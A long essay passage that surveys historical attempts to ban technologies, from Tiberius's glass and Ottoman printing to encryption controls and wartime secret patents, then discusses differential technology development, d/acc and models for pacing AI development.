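In Petronius's *Satyricon*, a Latin novel of the first century AD, a rich freedman tells his dinner guests a story about the emperor Tiberius, who ruled from 14 to 37. In the story, a craftsman showed Tiberius a glass cup that dented like bronze when it hit the floor, then hammered it back into shape. Tiberius asked whether anybody else could make such glass. When the man said no, Tiberius had him beheaded, because otherwise people would "treat gold like dirt" (translation reprinted by the Center for Inquiry, 1995).

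Pliny the Elder, writing in the 70s AD, had heard that someone destroyed the workshop of the inventor of flexible glass to protect the price of metals. According to Ancient Pages' *Flexible Glass* (2023), Pliny did not believe that anyone had invented it. More than a century later, the historian Dio Cassius wrote that the emperor Tiberius had the man killed out of envy. The accounts disagree about the punishment or the reason for it, and nobody has found a piece of the glass. The story mainly shows that Romans could imagine a ruler suppressing an invention to protect existing wealth.

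The story about Vespasian, emperor from 69 to 79, is easier to believe. In *The Life of Vespasian*, Suetonius describes an engineer who offered to move heavy columns to the Capitol cheaply. Vespasian paid him well for the invention but would not use it, because he wanted to feed the common people, who presumably earned wages by hauling. Suetonius wrote about forty years after Vespasian's death and is the only source.

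Vespasian turned down the device as a customer, for one job, and nothing suggests that he stopped private builders from using it. The episode therefore doesn't prove that Rome rejected labour-saving machines, though modern writers sometimes cite it as proof. A city can refuse an invention for its own building works without having the power to supervise anyone else's.

### The Ottoman ban on printing

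Many histories state that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s on pain of death, and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, argues that this story began as a rumour in Europe. According to Blair (2023), a historian of the book who taught Schwartz, Schwartz traced the citations back and found no copy of either decree. The first person to mention them was André Thevet, an unreliable French travel writer, who wrote in 1584, a century after the first supposed ban, and gave no evidence.

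The oldest surviving decree on printing, from 1588, is evidence against a ban. In it, Murad III ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. Luigi Marsigli, an Italian count who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war, denied that any ban existed. He thought the Turks did not print because they did not want to ruin the copyists, and he estimated that Constantinople had 90,000 of them. Sandberg, who also calls the evidence scant, dates the start of the supposed ban to 1423, before Gutenberg had printed anything.

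In the working paper *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2010, revised 2012), the economists Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin concede that nobody has established that the early decrees were genuine. They still think the sultans severely restricted printing in the Arabic script, which was then used for Turkish. Jewish immigrants had a press in Istanbul by 1493 and Armenians had one in the 1560s, but no officially approved press printed Turkish there until 1729. When Ahmed III authorised that press in 1727, he declared that the technique would be "unveiled like a bride" and not hidden again, which suggests that it had been deliberately kept hidden before.

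Their explanation is that a sultan could lose revenue from an invention that made his subjects richer. Suppose his subjects produce goods worth 1,000 a year and he taxes them at 10 per cent, collecting 100. They pay partly because religious scholars assure them that he is their rightful ruler. If printing raises output to 1,050 but weakens the scholars' influence, so that he can collect only 9 per cent, his revenue falls to 94.5. He will then restrict printing even though it would make the country richer. On this account, firearms raised both output and obedience, so the sultans adopted them quickly. The Ottomans would therefore fit Strauss's point about war, since they welcomed foreign guns while keeping out a foreign invention that threatened their regime.

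This would explain a ban if there was one, but it is not evidence that there was. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, reviews the same documents and concludes that there was a ban in practice, whatever its legal form. But a lack of customers can also explain a lack of printing. Ibrahim Müteferrika, the Hungarian convert who ran the new press, had printed only about sixteen works when he died in the 1740s. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, writes that his surroundings were not ready for him, and that printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire began in earnest only in the following century. If a ban had been holding back strong demand, lifting it should have had a larger effect.

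The printing permit of 1727 is better evidence of supervision than the supposed bans. After asking the empire's chief religious authority for an opinion, Ahmed III allowed the press to print dictionaries and books on subjects such as history, medicine and astronomy, but not books on religious law, theology, the sayings of the Prophet or the interpretation of the Koran. He also named four religious scholars to oversee the proofreading.

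### China's ships and Japan's guns

The history of China's sea bans is better established, but the bans have less to do with technology. Sandberg dates them from 1371 to 1727 and calls their content, length and effect highly debatable. The first Ming emperor prohibited private overseas trade, mainly to deal with pirates and rebels. Later governments relaxed the rules, restored them and changed their purpose. In the 1660s the Qing dynasty moved coastal people inland to isolate an enemy on Taiwan. The Ming court sent huge fleets as far as East Africa between 1405 and 1433, while the ban on private voyages was in force. The emperors were trying to control who went to sea, and Chinese shipbuilding suffered mostly as a side effect.

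Japan's retreat from firearms is the favourite example of advocates of restraint. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that after 1637 the Japanese stopped using guns for more than two centuries and went back to the sword. If he was right, Japan deliberately abandoned a weapon it knew how to make.

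Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians have rejected this since the 1980s, using local records that Perrin did not consult. Hideyoshi, the warlord who unified the country, ordered peasants in 1588 to hand over all weapons, including guns. But his officials cared mostly about who could carry swords, because swords marked the warrior class. Afterwards peasants kept guns for hunting and protecting their crops. In parts of the Kumamoto domain, they had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In 1745, the 955 households in the villages on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200.

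Enomoto's evidence suggests that the Japanese restrained the use of guns against people. In 1610, the shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan until 1867, threatened to wipe out any village that fought over land or water with guns, bows or spears. Peasants who rose against their lords usually fired guns only as signals, and the lords generally did not shoot at them. Villages also screened gun owners. When one man asked to keep his gun for another year, the village judged him selfish and gave it to somebody more trustworthy.

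Perrin's account may still be partly right about armies. lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, quotes a writer who thinks the shogunate kept regional lords from obtaining guns and then had no need to make many itself. That could be true even if villages had thousands of old hunting guns. The policy would also have depended on Japan having no foreign enemy to fear. After American warships arrived in 1853, the Japanese bought and copied modern weapons as fast as they could.

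Perrin also drew the general lesson that a country can do without growth and still be prosperous and civilised. In a mostly friendly review, *a giant step back*, Watt (1979) could not see how the episode proved this, even if it had happened as Perrin described.

### How an Amish district decides

The Amish, whom Deneen admires, judge tools by their effect on their community's way of life. They are Christians descended from the Anabaptists of sixteenth-century Europe. They number about 400,000, nearly all in the United States and Canada. They live in church districts of roughly 20 to 40 households, about as many as can meet for worship in a member's home.

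Each district has its own rules, the *Ordnung*, which are mostly unwritten. In a typical case, a member starts using a new device and nobody objects at first. The bishop and ministers watch how it affects the family and the neighbours. If it causes trouble, they ask the owner to put it away. Twice a year, before communion, they go over the rules at a meeting of all baptised members, women included, and ask everyone to agree. A seriously divided district may postpone communion until its members settle the matter.

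The Amish do not let members own cars, because a family with a car can work, shop and make friends far from other members, whereas a horse keeps them within a few miles. They do let members hire a driver. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, church leaders banned telephones from houses around 1910, partly because of gossip on shared lines. They later tolerated a shared telephone in a small shed at the end of a lane, where a farmer can call a vet but will not stay to chat instead of visiting someone. Many Amish districts accept gas grills, which keep families at home and bring neighbours over to eat.

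Local trials deal rather well with the Collingridge dilemma, because a district can let an invention in on a small scale, learn what it does, and act before everyone depends on it. Neighbouring districts make different choices, so members can see how an invention affected those who accepted it. The people who decide also live with the consequences.

The freedom to leave makes the Amish system more acceptable to liberals. The Amish baptise adults, so young people can try the outside world before they promise to keep the rules, and more than four in five join. Anyone who declines baptism can leave without formal punishment. But leaving is hard for someone whose schooling ended at fourteen and whose relatives are all Amish, and most districts shun members who leave after baptism.

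A state would find the method hard to copy. The Amish don't need inspectors because neighbours notice a car in a farmyard, but a city of a million people would need many. The Amish also don't try to stop other people from inventing or using things, and they rely on outsiders for hospitals, drivers and defence. They are pacifists inside a country with a very large army, so they have never had to face Strauss's problem about war.

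### Margarine and encryption

Canada's Parliament banned margarine in 1886, in a law that described butter substitutes as injurious to health. Sandberg attributes the ban largely to lobbying by the dairy industry. The government suspended it from 1917 to 1923 because of wartime shortages, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about health. Smugglers brought margarine in from Newfoundland, which was not yet part of Canada. In December 1948, the Supreme Court held that the federal government had no power to ban the manufacture and sale of margarine, and several provinces then restricted its colour so that it would not look like butter.

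Sandberg counts this ban among the less successful attempts at control. Yet the government kept a cheap and popular food out of most shops for the better part of six decades, so the ban worked fairly well as suppression. It was still a bad decision, and a supervisor who studied only whether bans last might follow the dairy farmers' example without asking whether the ban was justified.

The American controls on encryption had a more respectable purpose but were much less successful. In the early 1990s, officials treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and companies could generally export only products with short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, but in January 1997 a Berkeley student using about 250 computers found one by trial in three and a half hours. Stronger software was already available abroad. Phil Zimmermann had released his encryption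 program PGP in 1991, and it spread over the internet. To export it lawfully, his supporters published the source code as a book, which people in Europe scanned back into computers.

The government gave up most of the controls in 2000. Sandberg attributes their failure to the ease of moving code and algorithms across borders. Many programs kept accepting the weak export keys long after the law changed, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick web browsers and servers into using them.

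### Weapons and clones

International bans on weapons have a better record than these two cases might suggest, though each has a weakness as evidence. In 1977, governments agreed to the Environmental Modification Convention, which prohibits the hostile use of techniques that change the environment with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. The United States had seeded clouds during the Vietnam War to make supply routes muddy. Sandberg notes that the technique was limited and unreliable even then, so the states gave up very little, and their compliance since then is weak evidence that such bans work.

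The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons is a stronger case. States adopted it in October 1995, and it came into force in July 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross said that production of such weapons had appeared imminent, and that the protocol was the first ban on a weapon before its use in battle since the 1868 agreement on exploding bullets. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, so they could have built blinding weapons quite easily, but they have mostly not done so. They have, however, developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors, which Sandberg thinks may partly get round the protocol.

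After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, most countries condemned human reproductive cloning and many banned it. Nobody is known to have cloned a person. Scientists in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018, so the technique is probably no longer completely lacking. Sandberg thinks the bans have held because very few people want a clone. Most people who want a child have other ways to have one, and cloning animals still involves many failed pregnancies. By contrast, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos despite widespread condemnation, and announced in 2018 that twins had been born. His work offered parents something they might want, protection from HIV for their children.

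Most states have renounced both chemical and biological weapons, but they have set up inspections only for chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, an international organisation inspects factories and stockpiles. By 2023, the convention's members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Syria used chemical weapons even after it joined, and in 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Still, Sandberg judges that the weapons could be far more widespread than they are.

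The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's depositary states, secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while a party to it. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Other governments suspected the truth but could not prove it until after the Soviet Union fell. This is what we would expect from the game between two cities if neither can see what the other is doing.

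With nuclear weapons, scientists first tried to keep the knowledge itself from spreading. In 1939, Leo Szilard asked other physicists not to publish their work on chain reactions, but a group in Paris went ahead. One study reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) finds that Szilard had at best limited success. His efforts probably helped bring about the wider censorship that followed. But in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies then obtained many of the details.

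In 1946, the United States proposed that an international body own all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union refused. According to one study Hatz reviews, Soviet leaders saw the offer as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Since then, political pressure and control over the scarce materials needed to build nuclear weapons have limited them more than secrecy has.

### Secret patents

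The American government has a standing power to suppress the publication of inventions, and economists have measured its effects. Defence agencies can review patent applications. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), if the head of an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. An inventor who breaks the order can go to prison. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the agencies do not publish their current criteria, and that orders against private inventors are constitutionally suspect because they restrict speech in advance.

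In fiscal year 2025, the latest year with available figures, 6,543 secrecy orders were in force, according to *Your patent sucks*. Eighteen of that year's orders applied to private inventors with no government connection. The milder type of order mainly restricts export, so the total overstates how many inventions are completely hidden.

Each order lasts one year unless an agency renews it, so the system tests whether expiry dates restrain a supervisor. Patent Office figures collected in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,155 orders in force at the start of fiscal 2024. The government lifted 40 during the year, fewer than one in 150, and imposed 356 new ones. Nearly all the old inventions may still have been dangerous. But officials have their usual reason to err towards refusal, so an expiry date does little unless someone outside the agency has to approve the renewal.

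The best evidence on the effects comes from the Second World War. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies more than 11,000 secrecy orders that the Patent Office issued after July 1940, on inventions such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Four agencies reviewed the applications. Any one of them could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree before the office lifted an order. Inventors could not appeal. At the end of November 1945, the office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once.

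That let Gross measure the effect of secrecy. Because of when the war happened to end, an invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. He could therefore check whether the gap between secret and public patents was different for inventions that had been hidden longer. Simply comparing secret patents with public ones would be misleading, because officials chose the more important inventions to keep secret.

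Secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely than those from 1940 to be cited in a later patent, at least among companies without wartime research contracts. The difference showed up mostly in patents filed three or four years afterwards, and then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy deprived the country of a generation of follow-on inventions, but that people did not forget the original ideas for good.

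Companies changed their behaviour for longer. Those that received many orders in a field were more likely to stop patenting there, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small companies and those without government contracts reacted most strongly. Gross also searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical words from patent titles. Words from secret patents were almost entirely missing in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 they appeared about as often as words from other patents.

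To test whether the orders kept inventions secret, Gross traced the same kind of new words through a large collection of digitised books. Until 1945, authors used words from secret patents no more than words from public ones. Then use of the words from secret patents jumped and stayed higher. The government also had other security measures, so the patent orders were not solely responsible for the secrecy. Even so, thousands of valuable inventions seem to have stayed out of public view for several years, in a country with a free press and a busy industrial economy. It probably helped that most inventors wanted their side to win the war.

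### When bans hold

Sandberg thinks three conditions can help a ban on a technology work: the technology needs large, visible facilities or its use is hard to hide, few people want it, and there is a single point of decision and enforcement. He expects bans to fail under the opposite conditions.

| Case | Large, visible facilities | Weak demand | Single point of control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
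| Margarine in Canada | Partly | No | Yes | Held for decades, with smuggling |
| US encryption exports | No | No | No | Failed within about ten years |
| Environmental warfare | Partly | Yes | No | Held, but the technique barely works |
| Blinding lasers | No | Partly | No | Mostly held |
| Human cloning | No | Yes | No | Held so far |
| Chemical weapons | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly held, with serious breaches |
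| Biological weapons | No | Partly | No | One huge secret breach |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | No | Nine states have them |
| Wartime secret patents | No | No | Yes | Held until the government lifted the orders |

The cases fit reasonably well. Encryption met none of the conditions, and its controls collapsed. A ban does not seem to need all three, since cloning meets only the condition of weak demand, and the wartime patents met only one because every application passed through a single office. An Amish district that refuses cars meets all three, because everyone can see a car, few members want one badly enough to leave, and one meeting decides. But these entries are rough judgements about nine cases, and scoring them differently could make any of the conditions look more or less important.

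Demand also depends partly on the ban itself. Soldiers might have wanted blinding lasers more if governments had not declared them abhorrent, and a scientist who cloned a child today would probably lose his career. A rule that most people already accept can make an unpopular technology even less popular. This did not happen with margarine, presumably because few people outside the dairy industry thought it was shameful to want a cheap fat.

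Weak demand protects a community only if the technology needs many users, or a government, to do much damage. It would do little to prevent the use of the dyer's poison or the easily made bomb that Bostrom imagined, and there would be no large factory to inspect. Sandberg is also pessimistic, since none of the bans he looked at was completely effective.

He also observes that bans affect research and commerce more than the technology itself, because scientists and companies mostly obey the law and need funding. Bans on recreational drugs greatly reduced scientific research on them, while dealers kept selling and improving their products. This pattern helps a city that wants to stop an invention only a well-funded laboratory could produce. But if criminals can already make the invention, a ban may mainly stop research into making it safer.

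### Forgotten bans and easy bans

Any list like this one is a biased sample. Historians are likely to underestimate how often suppression succeeds, because failed bans leave records of smuggling, court cases and inventors' complaints, while an invention that a guild or a prince stopped in the workshop may leave no record. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because governments find it easiest to ban things that hardly anyone wants, and those bans then look like impressive self-restraint.

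Suppose governments have issued 100 bans. Sixty were on technologies many people wanted, and 12 of those held. Forty were on technologies almost nobody wanted, and 38 of those held. Someone who counts all the bans will conclude that half of them work, although only one in five bans on wanted technologies does. If 9 of those 12 successes were so complete that no record of them survives, someone who studies the recorded bans on wanted technologies will find 3 successes in 51 and conclude that such bans almost never work.

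Nobody knows how often societies have stopped useful technologies, so the common claim that none ever has is much less secure than it sounds. We also can't safely infer from cloning and weather warfare that governments could stop a technology that promised them wealth or victory. If the technology completion conjecture is right, even the successes in the table are only delays, and some are less than thirty years old.

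This problem is less severe for the wartime patents because the government kept a list of what it had suppressed. Gross could identify about three-quarters of the applications, including those that would otherwise have left no public trace before 1945. A state that wanted to know whether its bans worked could keep a sealed register of every invention it refused and open it to historians after a fixed number of years.

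## Differential technology development: changing the order in which technologies arrive

If most bans turn out to be delays, a community could plan how to use the delay. Differential technology development is the strategy of holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. The dyer's town probably can't keep a cheap poison secret forever, but it may be able to keep it secret until physicians have an antidote.

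### Where the idea came from

Bostrom named the strategy in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper about threats that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single violation could be fatal if the technology is a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild. He thought people could still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. So he proposed delaying dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies".

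Bostrom made this a general principle in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he also asked whether AI far beyond human ability should arrive before or after other dangerous technologies. His later wording, which *Differential technological development* quotes, emphasizes existential risk more and includes protection against natural dangers.

In October 2022, Sandbrink, Hobbs, Sandberg and two colleagues released a preprint that they believe was the first full academic treatment of the strategy. The strategy, in the definition Sandberg repeats in his own chapter, aims to "leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". This is narrower than Bostrom's version, because being beneficial is no longer enough reason to hurry a technology. A better plough is beneficial, but the strategy gives no reason to hurry it because it makes no other technology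 less dangerous.

This strategy can work only if somebody can foresee, or at least notice, what a technology does, and somebody can change when it arrives. Sandbrink et al. found that both are sometimes possible, and they became more modest about the strategy over time. At first they called it a principle. In a December 2023 revision, the same group, including Sandberg, called it one lens that may help people think of options, and not a substitute for wider governance of innovation. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the journal version, also dropped the old name.

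### Three kinds of protective technology

Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish protective technologies by how they act on the dangerous one:

- A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology so that it does less harm. Permissive action links, which the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s, are locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without a code.
- A defensive technology lowers the risk and leaves the dangerous technology as it is. A vaccine does this for an engineered virus.
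- A substitute offers similar benefits with less risk, as the newer refrigerants did when they replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

In the dyer's town, these would be a vat that burns off the residue, an antidote, and a different blue dye that leaves no poison. The border between the first two is blurry. Sandberg gives car safety as his example of a defensive technology, but manufacturers build seat belts and crumple zones into the car, so by the definitions above they look more like safety technologies.

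The differences matter because each kind fails in its own way. A safety technology works only if its owner installs it and leaves it switched on. The American military resented the locks on its nuclear weapons, and Sandberg reports that it lagged for many years in using them and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. An antidote works even against a poisoner, provided it reaches his victims in time. A substitute doesn't stop somebody who already wants the poison, but once honest dyers have switched to another blue, anyone still buying the old mineral looks suspicious.

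### Money, rules, purchases and publication

The mildest way to change the order in which technologies arrive is to change who gets research money. Sandberg thinks academics follow funding readily, perhaps too readily, and that new funds excite people, but closing an old one causes a fight. Extra money probably helps neglected subjects most, since researchers tend to learn more from the first studies in a new area than from later ones, and he considers it a good sign if the work is unglamorous.

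Withholding public funding has less effect than one might expect. In 1996, the US Congress barred federal funding for research that creates, harms or destroys human embryos, which cut off most federal work on embryonic stem cells. Private funders continued to support the research, and some states funded it themselves to keep researchers from leaving. The field survived, though it presumably advanced more slowly than it would have with federal money.

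Regulation can delay a dangerous activity until a safeguard is in place. Companies that synthesize DNA can check each order against a list of known pathogens, and a government could require this check. It will miss a pathogen that nobody has seen before, so Sandberg wants research into screening that does more than compare orders with a list.

Governments are also large customers. The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled, so an eightfold increase roughly halves the price. A buyer of expensive early panels therefore helps cheap ones arrive sooner. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably sped up their technologies by a decade or more, but Sandberg thinks they are poor models because each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race.

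Finally, editors, patent offices and researchers can withhold a dangerous result. The wartime secrecy orders on patents kept most of the inventions secret for only a few years. That may be long enough for differential development, though it would be a failure if the aim were to suppress an invention permanently.

### A worked example

Suppose a risky technology arrives in year 5 and the defence against it in year 15, and that each year in between carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk over those ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If the risky technology arrives in year 10 and the defence in year 12, there are only two dangerous years and the risk falls to about 4 per cent.

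| Risky technology arrives | Defence arrives | Years of danger | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | Year 15 | 10 | 18% |
| Year 5 | Year 12 | 7 | 13% |
| Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 10% |
| Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 | 4% |

Both technologies arrive in every row, so even someone who accepts that invention is inevitable has a reason to care about the order. Treating the two technologies differently also matters, because on these assumptions a general slowdown is worse than doing nothing. If all research ran at half speed, the technologies would arrive in years 10 and 30, and the risk would rise to 33 per cent. If all research ran a quarter faster, they would arrive in years 4 and 12, and the risk would fall to 15 per cent.

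However, the example generously assumes that the risk is the same every year, that it is zero before the technology arrives, and that the defence immediately removes all of it everywhere. If the defence instead removes only three-quarters of the risk, leaving 0.5 per cent a year, the total risk by year 65 is 36 per cent on the original schedule and 26 per cent on the improved one. Reordering still helps, but most of the remaining risk now comes after the defence has arrived.

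The example also assumes that changing when one technology arrives does not change when the other does, that nobody else introduces the risky technology early, and that nothing is lost by waiting. The last assumption is plainly false for any technology that people want.

### Clancy's model of faster science

Clancy tried to model both the harm of waiting and the danger of speed. He imagines a philanthropist who pays to improve scientific institutions, which speeds up science as a whole and makes people richer and healthier sooner. But he also supposes that science will at some point let people engineer viruses much deadlier than natural ones, and that the yearly risk will then jump. He calls the period that follows the time of perils, and faster science makes it start sooner. He leaves out dangers from advanced AI because companies outside the academic system drive most of the progress there.

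Clancy finds that if the new dangers cannot end civilisation, faster science does more good than harm as long as they kill, on average, less than about 0.15 per cent of people per year. In a population of 8 billion, that would be 12 million deaths a year. For comparison, the World Health Organization estimated that Covid-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 combined. The forecasts Clancy uses are well below this threshold, even though the specialists expected about 20 times as many deaths as the superforecasters did.

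Extinction changes the answer because the loss includes everyone who would have lived later. Suppose faster science adds one year to the time of perils, and this year carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. If the long-run future is worth 100 years of present welfare, the expected loss is a hundredth of one year's welfare, which the benefits of better medicine could easily outweigh. If it is worth a million years, the expected loss is 100 years' welfare. The result therefore depends on two numbers that nobody can measure, the yearly chance of extinction and the value of the distant future. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction risk, and acknowledges that this is a judgement.

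He also considers whether science might eventually end the time of perils. If it did, faster research would shorten that period, as in the example where all research ran a quarter faster.

The philanthropist in the basic model cannot choose between fields, so the model describes what happens when nobody changes the order in which technologies arrive. Still, the benefits in the model come from all of science, while the danger comes from a small part of biology. If that is roughly right, slowing all of science would sacrifice a great many benefits to avoid the danger, and separating the benefits from the danger even for a few years would be very valuable. But Clancy built the model around one kind of danger, so it is not evidence that danger is concentrated in this way.

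### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, made the best-known popular case for a version of this strategy in his essay *My techno-optimism*. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted technology to advance with few restraints. Buterin also wants technology to advance, but he wants people to favour technologies that protect rather than harm, and that spread power rather than concentrate it. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

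Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explains why he combines decentralization, defence and acceleration by considering what happens when one is missing. Without defence, attack is easy, and sooner or later someone will offer protection and stay in charge permanently. Without decentralization, people depend on a central authority that may itself be the source of the danger, or may simply be wrong, as when the World Health Organization was slow to accept that Covid-19 spreads through the air. Without acceleration, people give up the benefits of growth, while whoever cheats most cleverly gets ahead.

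He illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and a pocket device can detect the new virus from a breath. Nobody orders a lockdown, but about 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Together with the filters, this brings the average number of new infections per case below one. He also argues that protective tools are often useful in ordinary times. Solar panels and batteries, for example, make it harder to cut off a town's electricity and provide cheap power in the meantime. This partly answers the objection that a town pays for precautions every year and gets nothing back if the danger never comes.

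The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people worried about AI. They expected human-level AI within about three years and superintelligence three years after that, which would leave no time to install air filters and secure software worldwide. They argued that accelerating good technologies would then not be enough, and that governments must also slow the bad ones. Buterin largely accepted this and added back the slowing that his strategy had left out. He would begin with legal liability for harm, and if that proved too weak, he would want a means of cutting the world's AI computing power for a year or two.

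*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* raises two further doubts. The first is that disorder favours the attacker, because it has always been easier to blow something up than to keep it in order. This seems too general to settle much. Burning a house is easier than building one, but arson destroys few houses, partly because it is risky and fire brigades are fairly good. The second doubt, which is harder to answer, is that if AI improves very quickly, a small lead in intelligence may become a large lead in offensive power before any defence catches up. Defenders would have the same AI systems only if whoever was ahead chose to share them.

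### Telling protection from attack

The strategy assumes that people can tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, found that well-informed people often call the same technology obviously defensive and obviously offensive. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but it could let the country behind it strike first without fearing retaliation. Missiles kept for retaliation look offensive, though their purpose is to deter attack. Bostrom (2019) gives the related case of a sensor that tracks submarines. It harms nobody directly, but if it could find every missile submarine, it would make a nuclear first strike much safer for the attacker, and so more likely. A vaccine can also help an army that intends to spread the disease.

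Opinions about which technologies are protective also follow fashion. In 2002, Bostrom thought it desirable to develop superintelligence early, since it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective, and wonders whether this is only because people used to worry more about nanotechnology and now worry more about AI. He considers some cases clear, such as flame-retardant building materials, but even these need a caveat, because asbestos was a popular fireproof building material for decades and causes cancer.

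Sandberg replies that people disagree less about what makes a thing safer than about whether the thing is good. People who disagree about cars, for example, may all want better brakes. He thinks the judgement is most reliable when a protective technology acts directly on the problem and has few side effects, which rules out most general-purpose technologies. Nielsen proposes that several independent people keep re-evaluating each case. I would add that his hardest cases mostly involve two states that threaten each other, where whether a shield is defensive depends on what its owner plans to do. *Beyond Defensive Technology* also questions whether supposedly defensive technologies are really used for defence. The difficulty is much smaller when the danger comes from accidents or nature, because protection such as an air filter against influenza does not threaten an opponent.

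### Protective research that speeds the danger

Defending against a weapon usually requires studying it. Researchers who modify viruses to learn which ones might start a pandemic may help to prevent one, but they may also publish instructions for making a dangerous virus or let one escape. In the worked example, the risk depends only on the gap between the arrival of the danger and the arrival of the defence. If a research programme brings the defence forward from year 15 to year 12, as its funders asked, but also brings the danger forward from year 5 to year 1, the gap grows from 10 years to 11 and the total risk rises to 20 per cent.

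The usual answer is to prefer defences that work without detailed knowledge of the attack. Air filters and masks stop a virus whether or not anyone has studied it, and researchers can develop a vaccine against a whole family of viruses without creating a new and deadlier member of that family. Encouragingly, cryptographers began building encryption to resist quantum computers long before any quantum computer could break the older kind. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 did not come from quantum computing, and they do not affect the new standards. The defence existed before the attack, although many systems had yet to adopt it.

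When a defence does require dangerous knowledge, timing the publication may help. The dyer's town could pay two physicians to study the residue in a locked room and release only the antidote. That works if nobody can work out the poison from the antidote, but a good chemist may be able to.

### Rivals who ignore the order

A country that delays a dangerous technology may only ensure that someone else gets it first. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes how competitors rush to deploy because a rival may take the benefits if they wait. Bostrom imagines the leaders of the Manhattan Project learning of a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion will set fire to the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would settle the question. They would have wanted everybody to wait but feared that Hitler would not, so they might well have gone ahead.

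This objection mostly concerns delay. Nobody needs a rival's consent to develop a defence sooner. Sandberg points out that the unilateralist's curse, by which one mistaken actor can release a dangerous invention on everyone, becomes a blessing when the invention is protective. If five funders each independently have a 30 per cent chance of recognising that an antidote is worth paying for, the chance that at least one of them does is 83 per cent. Once the recipe is public, even cities that dismissed the antidote can use it.

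Speeding up protective technologies therefore still works fairly well when countries are rivals. In the worked example, though, it lowers the risk only from 18 per cent to 13, while delay alone lowers it to 10. Those figures depend on the dates chosen, but a country that relies on acceleration alone may be giving up the larger part of the benefit. Nielsen also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. He compares them to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they would not stop a determined burglar.

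### Whether delay buys protection

Even without rivals, the value of a delay depends on how people use it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models rules for pacing AI and finds that some can make matters worse. One rule limits how dangerous development can be at any moment. Other rules reserve a minimum amount of computing power for research, or pause development while safety research continues. When safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the model's main estimate, the ceiling on danger raises the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, while the computing minimums lower it by 15 points and the pause lowers it by about 20.

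The ceiling fails because weak safety research makes the slow period very long, and a small annual risk over a long period can add up to more than a larger one over a short period. A risk of 2 per cent a year for ten years totals 18 per cent, whereas 1 per cent a year for thirty years totals 26 per cent. The results depend heavily on how the model treats safety research and danger, and under one set of assumptions even the minimums raise the risk. Overall, though, the results support differential development over simply slowing down, because the rules that did better when safety research was weak were the ones that kept protective work going.

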